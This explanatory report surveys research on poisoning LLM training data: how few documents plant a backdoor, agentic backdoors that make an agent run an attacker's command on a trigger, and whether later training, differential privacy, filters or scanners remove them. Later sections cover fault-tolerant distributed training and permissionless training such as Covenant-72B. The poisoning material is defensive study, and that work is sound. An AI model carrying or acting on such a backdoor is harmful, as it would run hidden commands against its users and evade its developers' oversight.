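*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments by researchers from Anthropic (which makes the Claude models), the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute (a British research centre). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, including all those with 7 or 13 billion parameters, received the usual 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens, over 20 times as many as the smallest. The other half were models of the two smaller sizes, trained on half or double the usual amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each dataset.

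The planted behaviour was harmless. The model was supposed to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. To test this, the researchers gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably worse.

With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed. With 250, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. Anthropic's charts show a final increase of about 240 for the smallest model and 400 or more for the others. With 500 documents, the results for the four model sizes were hard to tell apart.

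The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. Earlier work had assumed that attackers could poison 0.1% of the data. For the largest model, that would take about 155,000 documents of the same length.

The backdoor appeared once a model had seen enough poisoned documents, regardless of how much clean text came between them. Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the diluting effect of more clean text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught an existing model to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that included a trigger. In the fine-tuning test, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) reports a similar result for reinforcement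 learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its own answers.

The share of poisoned data still matters for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse models predicted clean text after training on partly corrupted data. The damage grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share, and larger models were more sensitive to the corruption. A backdoor probably behaves differently because ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so clean documents do little to correct what the model has learned about it.

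### More harmful behaviour

The largest model in the 2025 experiment had 13 billion parameters, and the experiment did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic also cautions that the pattern may not hold for more harmful behaviour. Experiments in 2026 studied harmful behaviour and later training, but in smaller models.

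Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that makes an AI agent run an attacker's command on its user's computer. They trained models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn the models into agents. The table shows how often an agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts, so the success rate per attempt is lower.

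| Model size | Trigger that occurs in the user's own request | Rare trigger that the attacker must place in front of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command, and they did as well on ordinary benchmarks as unpoisoned models.

However, 0.1% of the data was roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed, the effect was much weaker: the largest model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts containing the rare trigger. That figure comes from a single training run. All the models also trained on the same amount of text, so the experiment does not show whether the number of documents needed for this attack stays constant as datasets grow.

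### Whether later training removes a backdoor

In the 4-billion-parameter agent, later training barely changed the success rate of the more effective trigger. It was 92.0% after fine-tuning on example conversations, 91.3% after preference training, which teaches a model to favour better answers over worse ones, and 92.7% after reinforcement learning.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean preference training switched off a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, in models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The backdoor made models answer harmful requests, which the preference training taught them to refuse. The agents' later training included no examples that contradicted the planted behaviour, which may explain why the behaviour survived.

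Larger models can retain less of the poison than smaller ones. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an attack through public discussion pages that makes a model favour one name over another. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the bias, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The bias affects ordinary answers without any trigger, so clean fine-tuning has more opportunity to correct it.

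Souly and colleagues found that further clean training gradually weakened their language-switching backdoor, and that the speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. Later training sometimes removes a backdoor, but developers can't rely on it to remove one they don't know about.

### Group privacy

An attacker with 250 documents has 250 records, while the definition of DP compares datasets that differ by one. Applying the definition repeatedly gives a guarantee for the whole group. Let D₀ be the clean dataset, D₁ the same data with one poisoned document added, and so on up to D_k. Let S be the set of finished models that contain the backdoor. With δ = 0,

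Pr[M(D_k) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D_{k−1}) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D_{k−2}) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(D₀) ∈ S]

The k poisoned documents can therefore multiply the probability of a backdoor by at most e^(kε). Limiting that factor to e for 250 documents requires ε = 1/250 = 0.004 per document.

| Poisoned documents | Largest factor at ε = 0.004 | At ε = 0.1 | At ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.004 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
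| 10 | 1.04 | 2.7 | 22,026 |
| 250 | 2.7 | 72 billion | about 10¹⁰⁸ |

If clean training had a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing the backdoor by accident, a factor of 72 billion would still cap the attacker's chance of success at about 7%. A factor of 10¹⁰⁸ would put the cap far above 100%, so it would place no limit on that chance.

The δ term also grows with the group size k. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) gives it as δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). With VaultGemma's ε of 2 and δ of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, this term alone exceeds 1 once an attacker controls 13 sequences. More precise accounting for Gaussian noise gives a better bound, but it also weakens as the group grows.

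The number k counts units of privacy, which aren't always documents. Gboard's guarantee covers everything one phone contributes, so an attacker who types 250 poisoned messages on one phone counts as one unit, provided the phone clips its updates. A per-author guarantee would similarly count all of one author's web pages as one unit, if developers knew who wrote each page.

### Backdoors in privately trained models

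An attack can fail even when a bound doesn't rule it out, because the bound describes only the worst case. In *Amulet*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) tested this on Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned to classify 67,349 film review extracts as positive or negative. Their backdoor made the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger word appeared. The table compares ordinary training with DP-SGD, the private training method Google used for VaultGemma.

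| Poisoned records | Attack success without DP | With ε = 8 | With ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

Private training with ε = 1 nearly eliminated the backdoor when there were 67 poisoned records, even though the group bound allows them to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 10²⁹. It made almost no difference when there were 3,367. Waheed and colleagues explain that clipping and noise suppress a few poisoned records because they are outliers, while thousands of them push the model in a common direction, like a real pattern in the data.

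Accuracy on clean reviews fell from about 96% to 94% at ε = 8 and to between 88% and 90% at ε = 1, but the stricter budget gave little extra protection. This suggests that clipping, which both settings use, may matter more than the amount of noise, although the experiment did not test the two separately.

Researchers have disagreed for years about whether privacy training itself protects models from poisoning. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes an early explanation, in which poisoned examples produce unusually large gradients that point in unusual directions. Privacy training clips the gradients, which limits their size, and adds noise, which makes their direction matter less. Other researchers replied that the protection might come from training settings unrelated to privacy.

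Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, found support for both views in image models. More noise reduced the attack's success, but the clipping limit and the learning rate also had large effects. At ε = 1, DP-SGD stopped the backdoor when the attacker had poisoned no more than 10% of one class of images, but it lowered accuracy by about 10 points. DP-SGD became less effective as the poisoned share of the class grew.

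The best defence tested was PATE with its privacy noise turned off. PATE splits the data among many separate models (200 in these tests), which vote on the labels used to train a final model. Discarding examples on which too few models agreed removed much of the poison. Without the noise, PATE gives no privacy guarantee, so some of the protection that people credit to DP can come from other parts of a private training method.

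These experiments used classifiers, and none poisoned a language model during private pretraining. In pretraining, DP treats 250 poisoned pages the same as 250 honest pages on an obscure subject, so privacy strong enough to block the effect of the poisoned pages would probably also prevent the model from learning from the honest ones.

### Source records and filters

Developers can also try to keep poison out of the dataset by recording where each item came from and what it contained when they chose it. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses, and the content at an address can change after the list is published. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of 400 million images with captions, for about $60 by changing the content at some of these addresses. A digital fingerprint of the original content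 would reveal the change, but it would not detect content that was malicious from the start.

Preferring reputable sources reduces the risk of poisoning but does not remove it. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text.

Filters that look for low-quality text are poor at catching poisoned text because it can be well written. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compared three published sets of poisoned data with clean versions of the same data and found that the shares passing standard filters differed by at most 6.4 percentage points. One widely used quality classifier accepted 42.6% of the text from Poison Fountain, a source of deliberately corrupted text, but 11.2% of real English web pages.

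Filters that flag unusual text have a similar weakness. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), a perplexity filter set to wrongly flag at most 5% of clean examples caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in two others. The filter flags text that is hard to predict, but the poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text. In a test described in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean ones, most configurations of three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge found no poison. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that some poison can survive filtering even when the defender knows exactly how the attack works.

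The best result comes from *TraceGuard* (2026), a filter for images with captions. It caught 98.4% of the poison on average and wrongly removed 5.4% of the clean data. Competing filters caught between 7% and 47% of the poison. If a text filter did as well as *TraceGuard*, only 4 of 250 poisoned documents would remain, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant the gibberish backdoor. But an attacker could respond by publishing about 15,600 documents, of which 250 would get past the filter. Hu and colleagues therefore argue that filters need to catch nearly everything.

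Another filter, ONION, deletes words that look out of place, both from the training data and from what users later type. Waheed and colleagues found that it kept the success rate of the attack on film reviews to about 8% or less, even with 3,367 poisoned records, and reduced accuracy by about two points. ONION removed the trigger every time, but the trigger was a nonsense word, and the filter would have much more trouble with a trigger that occurs naturally in users' requests.

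### Searching the finished model

A developer can also look for a backdoor after training. Microsoft built a scanner that tries to make a model reproduce poisoned examples it has memorised, and searches them for recurring phrases that could be triggers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), in tests on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, it detected 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. These results cover backdoors with a fixed output. When the backdoor made models write insecure code, the scanner found a working trigger in most, but not all, of the six models tested. It may also miss triggers that depend on context.

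Detecting poisoning is harder for someone who downloads a model and has neither the training data nor a clean version to compare it with. *ToxScreen* (2026) provides a set of poisoned models for testing detection methods under these conditions.

Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run. Whatever the trigger, the attack does damage only when the agent executes a command. Developers can confine the agent to an isolated environment, allow only certain commands, or require a person to approve risky ones.

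### Cleaning data that nobody may read

Anthropic describes poisoning as somewhat favouring defenders, because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents first and the defender can then inspect the data and the model. Privacy protections can remove part of this advantage. For example, Google cannot search the messages on people's phones for poison, and secure aggregation also hides the individual updates those phones send.

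An automatic filter could run where the data are stored, without anyone reading them. On a phone, an attacker could turn the filter off. A hospital could run it on its own computers, but the engineers might not have permission to open the records it flags. At TraceGuard's false-positive rate, a filter would remove about 1,080 of 20,000 genuine patient letters, and nobody could check whether they were poisoned or just unusual. If many of the removed letters concerned rare diseases, the model would be less accurate about those diseases.

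DP-SGD works without anyone reading the data, which makes it more useful here than you would expect from its weak group guarantee. But it may interfere with searches of the finished model, since Microsoft's scanner relies on the memorisation that DP is meant to prevent. Checking an agent's commands doesn't require access to the training data, but the checker can see what the agent is doing for its user.

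## Decoupled DiLoCo and training that continues when chips fail

Training can also go wrong without an attacker. The largest models train on tens of thousands of chips that work in step, so a fault in one chip can stop all the others. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, April 2026) describes a method that divides the chips into groups, so that the others keep training when one group fails. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, 88% of the computing time went into useful training, compared with 58% for a conventional method that also adapts to failures. The new method deals with chips that stop or slow down, but a chip that keeps running and calculates wrongly can still damage the model.

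### Why one failed chip stops the others

Developers train most large models with data parallelism. Several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and calculate a gradient from different examples. They then average the gradients and apply the same update, so the copies stay identical. No group can begin the next step until every gradient has arrived, which means one failed chip stalls them all. The software connecting the chips usually can't add or remove chips during a run, so the whole job has to restart.

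The training run restarts from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the parameters, the optimiser's internal state and the current position in the training data. The chips then repeat any training done since that checkpoint.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training on about 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs). Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the unexpected interruptions. According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), automated recovery still kept the job doing useful training more than 90% of the time.

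Larger clusters fail more often and take longer to restart. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) estimate that a 100,000-GPU cluster at Meta would have a failure every 18 minutes. A full restart takes up to 10 minutes, partly because reconnecting 98,000 GPUs takes about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000. A 10-minute restart leaves 8 minutes of training in every 18, or 44%, before counting the work the GPUs have to repeat.

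### A failure every 26 seconds

If chips fail independently, the failure rate of a cluster grows in proportion to its size:

time between failures in the cluster = time between failures of one chip / number of chips

A year has about 31.5 million seconds. If each of 1.2 million chips fails once a year on average, the cluster has a failure about every 26 seconds.

Google's simulations assume one failure per chip per year. Llama 3's training run had a much lower rate, with 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days across 16,384 GPUs, or about one per GPU every 5.8 years. At that rate, 1.2 million chips would have a failure every two and a half minutes. But *TrainMover* (2024) cites another figure from Meta, 7.9 hours between failures for a job with 1,024 GPUs, or about one failure per GPU every 11 months. Google's assumption is therefore pessimistic but within the range seen in real clusters.

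Engineers measure the time lost to failures by goodput, the share of allocated computing time spent on useful training steps. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) reports that training of Google's Gemini 2.5 models reached 93%. Spare hardware helps keep goodput high. A full cluster of Google's Ironwood hardware has 9,216 chips, so it can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each and keep 16 blocks of 64 chips in reserve. Optical switches can connect a spare block in place of a broken one.

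*Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that Google also used elastic training for these models. When a chip fails, the system drops the affected block of chips, called a slice, and continues on the remaining slices at about 97% of normal speed until the dropped slice recovers. All the chips have to pause for tens of seconds while the system reorganises, but waiting for replacement machines would take ten minutes or more. A pause of that length has little effect if it happens every three hours, but in a cluster of 1.2 million chips, failures would be so frequent that the pauses would take up a large part of the run.

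### Local steps and an outer update

Decoupled DiLoCo builds on *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023), a method for training language models on groups of chips with slow connections between them. DiLoCo adapts federated averaging, the method used in Gboard. Each group, called a learner, starts from the same parameters and trains on its own data for many steps without communicating with the others. The learners then average their changes and apply the result to the shared model in an outer update. This update uses Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the earlier outer updates and produces much better models than simply adding the average to the shared parameters.

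In the 2023 experiments, training with eight learners worked as well as conventional training and used 500 times less communication. But every learner still had to finish its local steps before an outer update could happen, so one broken learner could hold up all the others.

### How the new design avoids waiting

Decoupled DiLoCo adds a central synchroniser, which holds the shared model and runs on ordinary processors. The design splits the model's parameters into 24 fragments. At each training step, the learners send one fragment to the synchroniser, so each fragment is updated once every 24 steps. The learners continue training during the exchange. About two steps later, they receive the updated fragment, which replaces their own version.

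The synchroniser needs this fragment from only a minimum number of learners, called the quorum, which was one in most of the experiments. The update leaves out any learner that has crashed or fallen too far behind.

Once it has a quorum, the synchroniser waits a little longer so that more learners can contribute. This grace window uses only spare time:

spare time = 2 × length of a step − (time to reach a quorum + time to synchronise)

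There are 6 seconds to spare if a step takes 5 seconds, reaching a quorum takes 1 second and synchronising takes 3. The synchroniser can wait for part of that time without delaying any learner.

Learners may have done different amounts of work by then, so the synchroniser gives each one a weight:

weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed / steps taken)

Suppose one learner has taken 24 steps of 1,000 tokens each. A second runs at half speed and has taken 12 steps of the same size. A third has lost half its chips, so it has taken 24 steps of only 500 tokens each. The three learners are weighted in the ratio 4 to 2 to 1. The second and third have both processed 12,000 tokens, but the second counts twice as much because larger batches give more reliable gradients.

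The learners' changes tend to point in nearly perpendicular directions, which makes a plain average too short. The average of eight perpendicular changes of equal length is about 35% as long as each one. For most of the model, the synchroniser therefore averages the lengths and directions separately and multiplies the results. This keeps the size of an update about the same however many learners take part.

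A learner that pauses briefly resumes with its old parameters, and the regular flow of fragments brings it up to date. After a longer absence, it copies the parameters and optimiser state of a healthy learner. The other learners keep training during the transfer, and the returning learner stores any fragments that arrive and applies them at the end. The system limits this recovery to 24 of the synchroniser's steps, so the returning learner's parameters are never much older than the other learners'.

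The team compares its design with the CAP theorem (consistency, availability and partition tolerance), a result about databases spread over several machines. If a fault cuts the connection between the machines, such a database must either refuse some requests or risk giving outdated answers. In training, consistency means that every chip works from the same parameters, availability means that training continues when hardware fails, and partition tolerance means that it continues when connections are slow or unreliable.

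Conventional training prioritizes consistency, so all chips stop when one does. Decoupled DiLoCo gives up exact consistency, and its learners hold slightly different models at any moment. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, so the comparison is only an analogy. A bank can't show two balances for the same account, but a model may still learn well from slightly outdated parameters, though this has to be tested experimentally.

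### Goodput in the simulations

The table shows goodput at one failure per chip per year. Both columns for a single group describe conventional data-parallel training.

| Simulated chips | Time between failures | Single group, not elastic | Single group, elastic | Eight learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 3.5 minutes | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 300,000 | 105 seconds | 57% | 80% | 96% |
| 600,000 | 53 seconds | 38% | 69% | 94% |
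| 1.2 million | 26 seconds | 27% | 58% | 88% |
| 2.4 million | 13 seconds | 18% | 40% | 80% |

Eight learners of 150,000 chips each, 1.2 million in total, had the same goodput as one elastic group of 150,000 chips. A failure interrupts only the learner where it happens, and at least one of the eight was training practically all the time.

Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares the 88% with the 27% for training without elasticity. The 58% for elastic training is a fairer comparison, because Google had already used that method for Gemini 2.5.

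To test whether high goodput came with a worse model, the team trained a model with 5 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, under the failure rate for 1.2 million chips. With Decoupled DiLoCo, the model averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks and 58.6 on image-understanding benchmarks. Elastic training under the same conditions gave 69.7 and 59.4. Results were similarly close for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

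The 5-billion-parameter models' scores diverged more after further training meant to make them more useful. On a knowledge test, the model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo under simulated failures scored 18.3, while a conventional model trained without failures scored 21.4. On a maths test, the Decoupled DiLoCo model scored higher, at 28.7 against 23.8. The largest model in the benchmark comparisons had 9 billion parameters, so it is somewhat uncertain whether the results hold for models of the size that companies now sell.

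### What happens without the grace window

In another experiment, eight learners on two types of Google chip trained a model with 2 billion parameters. The slowest learner was 18% slower than the fastest, and the researchers added a further 10% of artificial variation in speed.

| Quorum | Grace window | Goodput | Text average | Vision average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All eight learners | No | 84% | 54.4 | 37.6 |
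| One learner | No | 100% | 51.4 | 25.7 |
| One learner | Yes | 100% | 55.3 | 37.0 |

Waiting for all eight learners left the faster ones idle. Removing the wait ended the idle time but cut the average vision score from 37.6 to 25.7, because the synchroniser usually merged only one learner's work at a time. The grace window recovered nearly all of the loss without reducing goodput. The score on one vision test, which uses university-level questions, remained well below the original (12.2 compared with 19.3). Goodput was 100% in both the worst run and the best, so goodput alone isn't enough to measure resilience.

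### Simulated failures and real hardware

The team simulated the failures and trained the models on thousands of real chips rather than millions. When a simulated chip failed, the software left out its slice and reduced the real batch size in proportion. The benchmark scores therefore come from models Google actually trained, while the goodput figures depend on assumptions about how hardware fails.

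One of those assumptions is that failures occur independently. A power cut or a faulty software update could stop several learners at once. The simulated failures also affect only the learners' chips, not the synchroniser, on which the whole design depends. Google considers the synchroniser's processors highly stable but still saves checkpoints in case the whole system has to restart.

Google tested the design over real long-distance connections by training a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, using links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The run was more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same distances. The researchers call this comparison somewhat contrived, because a company planning conventional training across regions would have arranged faster links.

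Meta has stronger evidence that isolating failures works at scale. Salpekar and colleagues tested a related method on 98,000 real GPUs. The method divides the GPUs into replicas, typically 10 to 20, and restarts only the replica that fails. A returning replica copies the current parameters from the others and contributes a zero gradient for one step, after which its model matches theirs. The method cut the pause after a failure from 10 minutes to 3, which raises effective training time from 44% to 80% at the estimated failure rate. Meta's replicas still exchange gradients at every step, so the test did not cover DiLoCo's looser coordination. The check on the quality of the resulting models also used only 256 GPUs.

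### Chips that calculate wrongly

A chip can also return a wrong result without crashing or reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Decoupled DiLoCo does nothing specific to prevent it. The affected learner keeps training, reports the usual number of tokens and receives its usual weight, so its errors enter the shared model. With a quorum of one, the faulty learner may be the only contributor to an update. A learner returning from a long absence might also copy its parameters from the faulty one.

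Averaging lengths and directions separately gives partial protection against a faulty learner. Suppose seven equally weighted learners send changes of length 1, and an eighth, faulty learner with the same weight sends a change of length 1,000. The faulty direction gets only an eighth of the weight, but the average length is about 126, so the update is still far too large. A median or another form of robust aggregation could limit the length, but these methods work best when honest updates are similar, and here they are nearly perpendicular.

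The harm depends partly on which bit of a number is wrong. Google's chips often use a 16-bit format with 8 bits for the exponent, which sets a number's scale, and 7 for the fraction, which sets its precise value. Flipping the last fraction bit of 0.5 changes it to about 0.504, which would hardly affect training, but flipping the first exponent bit changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

*Gemini* (2023) reported that Google expected silent corruption to affect the training of its first Gemini models every week or two. In a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues attributed 37 interruptions, or 5.5% of the total, to silent corruption and other numerical faults. All 37 came from seven machines, but finding the cause took between several hours and several days. In one case, the values of 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. These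 counts exclude any corruption that went undetected.

*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) found that some undetected errors act like harmless noise, while others cause brief jumps in the model's prediction error or permanently shift its parameters. The proposed remedy checks for suspicious updates and recomputes the latest training step when one appears. It worked on models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

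Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that the effect of an error made while the model is making its predictions depends on where the error occurs. The most lasting damage came from errors in the calculations that determine which parts of a text the model relates to one another. The effect of errors in computing gradients depended less on location and more on the scale of the numbers involved. The researchers therefore recompute only the most sensitive part and use checks that need less computation elsewhere, which added 1.65% to 6.76% to training time. Their two test models had about a billion parameters or fewer, so the added time for a large model is uncertain.

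### Finding the faulty chip

A jump in the model's error can be a sign of a fault. ByteDance uses a system that looks for fivefold jumps in the error or the size of the gradients. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* points out that the fault has already affected training by the time a jump appears. A fault that causes only small errors may never produce such a jump.

Repeating a calculation can catch smaller errors. Meta switches off the features that make results vary slightly between runs, then trains on one machine several times with the same data. Every run should produce an identical checkpoint, so any difference points to a faulty machine. The machine can't do its normal work during the test, and a chip that fails only at certain temperatures may still pass.

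During normal training, Ironwood chips use idle parts of their vector units to rerun randomly chosen operations on neighbouring circuits and compare the results. Jouppi and colleagues report that this does not affect speed and has consistently found defective chips that every other screening method missed. Google tests the matrix multipliers, which do most of the arithmetic, with a built-in self-test that runs before installation and during operation.

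In Decoupled DiLoCo, small differences in timing decide which learners contribute to each update, so two runs from the same starting point normally produce different models, which would make such comparisons harder. The system therefore records which learners contributed, when they received updates and when they failed. Google can use this record to repeat a run bit for bit. The team does this to study failures, but replaying a suspicious stretch of training on other chips could also reveal a chip that had calculated wrongly.

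These checks work because chip faults are not deliberate. A dishonest operator could calculate correctly during a test and send altered parameters at other times. Each learner reports how many tokens it has processed, so the operator could also overstate that number to gain a larger weight. Google controls all the learners and the synchroniser, so it has little reason to expect such behaviour and can stop the run whenever it wants. If strangers supplied the machines, Google would have more reason to expect cheating and could no longer stop the run at will.

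## Covenant-72B and training among strangers on the internet

Covenant-72B, a language model finished in March 2026, was trained on machines whose owners could join without permission, whereas Google owned every machine in its Decoupled DiLoCo experiments. The company Covenant AI organised the training with researchers at Mila, a Canadian research institute. About 20 participants at a time trained the 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, and Bittensor, a blockchain network, paid them in cryptocurrency. The model is about as good as Meta's LLaMA-2-70B from 2023. The system for judging participants can detect those who do no useful work, but it would probably miss someone who does useful work while planting a backdoor.

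### The participants

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) required each participant, or peer, to have at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. These are data-centre chips, so ordinary people with gaming computers could not take part. An average of 24.4 peers sent an update in each round. At most 20 of those updates could go into the model, and an average of 16.9 did. The surplus peers replaced any that dropped out.

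At least 70 network identities contributed over the whole run. The paper treats this as the minimum number of participants because an identity can change hands. However, the actual number could be lower, since one person can register several identities.

Training worked in rounds, as in DiLoCo, and the peers exchanged updates after every 30 steps. It took about 6,190 rounds, or three months if the rounds ran without a break. Peers could come and go without stopping the run, but the developers had to lengthen the training schedule partway through because too few peers had joined to reach the planned number of tokens in time.

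### Compressing the updates

At 32 bits per parameter, one peer's update would be 291 gigabytes. Home connections typically upload about 60 megabits per second, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). At that speed, sending the update would take almost 11 hours. The peers used SparseLoCo, a method that reduces the update to about 2 gigabytes.

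SparseLoCo divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. It rounds each change to one of four values, which takes 2 bits, and uses another 12 bits to give the change's position in the block. The compression is therefore

(4,096 × 32) / (64 × (2 + 12)) ≈ 146

Sending 64 of 4,096 changes leaves out more than 98% of them, so each peer keeps a record of what it did not send. In the next round, it adds 95% of that remainder to its new changes before choosing the largest ones to send. The table shows this, without the rounding, for a block of four parameters from which the peer may send only one change.

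| | Parameter 1 | Parameter 2 | Parameter 3 | Parameter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in round 1 | **0.9** | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| Remainder after sending the largest | 0 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| New change in round 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| New change plus 95% of the remainder | 0.1 | **0.68** | 0.105 | 0.09 |

The peer sends 0.9 in the first round and 0.68 in the second. It will eventually send an update for any parameter that keeps changing in the same direction, even if none of its changes is large.

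*Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which introduced SparseLoCo, shows that adding this kind of selection alone to DiLoCo does not work well. SparseLoCo also drops the momentum from DiLoCo's outer update, and the stored remainders serve a similar purpose by carrying earlier changes forward. In the paper's tests, SparseLoCo trained better models than DiLoCo whether the machines communicated every 15, 30, 50 or 100 steps, and rounding to 2 bits caused no visible loss of quality.

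In the Covenant run, each round consisted of 20 minutes of training and about 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were training 94.5% of the time. The figure was about 82% for INTELLECT-1, an earlier model that the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet. INTELLECT-1 had only 10 billion parameters and its machines exchanged updates every 100 steps, but each exchange took 8.3 minutes.

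The 70-second figure is for nodes that download at no more than 500 megabits per second. At that speed, a peer would need about ten minutes to download 19 updates of 2 gigabytes each. The reported time makes sense if the limit applies to each of a peer's eight chips, for a total of 4 gigabits per second. Few homes have a connection that fast, so "over the internet" here probably means between data centres.

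### Scoring and paying peers

Covenant AI judged the peers with a system called Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, had first used to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. A validator, a machine that checks the peers' work, applies a peer's update to a copy of the shared model and measures how much the loss (the prediction error) falls:

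loss score = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D)

Here θ stands for the shared parameters, Δ for the peer's update, D for a random sample of training text, and β for a small step size. Δ is the old parameters minus the new ones, so subtracting it applies the update. If the loss falls from 2.500 to 2.497, the score is 0.003.

These scores vary widely from round to round, and the validator has time to test only some peers in each round. Gauntlet therefore uses the scores only to rank the peers it has just tested. It feeds the rankings into OpenSkill, a rating system designed for multiplayer games, which rates each peer on its results over many rounds.

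Because all updates are public, a peer could try to earn money by copying someone else's. To prevent this, Gauntlet assigns each peer its own portion of the data and tests whether the peer's update improves the model more on that portion than on random text. It records +1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't, and keeps a running average for each peer. An honest peer's average rises above zero, while a copier's stays near zero because the copied update came from different data. Gauntlet also checks that updates arrive on time and in the right format, and that each peer's model closely matches the validator's. Each failure multiplies the peer's average by 0.75.

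The peer's final score is its rating multiplied by this average. Its share of the payment is proportional to the square of the difference between its score and the lowest score. Three peers with scores of 1, 3 and 5 would receive nothing, 20% and 80%. This encourages owners to use all their chips to run one strong peer instead of registering many weak ones. The system averages the updates from the highest-scoring peers, rescaling them so that an unusually large one doesn't dominate.

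### Benchmark scores

The table compares Covenant-72B's percentage scores with those of INTELLECT-1 and two models trained in conventional data centres. K2 is an open model that the LLM360 project described in a January 2025 report. MMLU consists of exam questions on many subjects, and WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to.

| Benchmark | Covenant-72B | K2, 65 billion parameters | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1, 10 billion |
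|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 71.8 |
| PIQA | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 | 77.4 |
| HellaSwag | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| WinoGrande | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 43.8 |

Covenant-72B roughly matches LLaMA-2-70B after training on just over half as many tokens. Its lead on MMLU comes from the last 14 billion tokens, which were higher-quality text that included instructions, code and mathematics. Before that phase, it scored 62.5, below both K2 and LLaMA-2-70B. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison partly reflects the choice of data.

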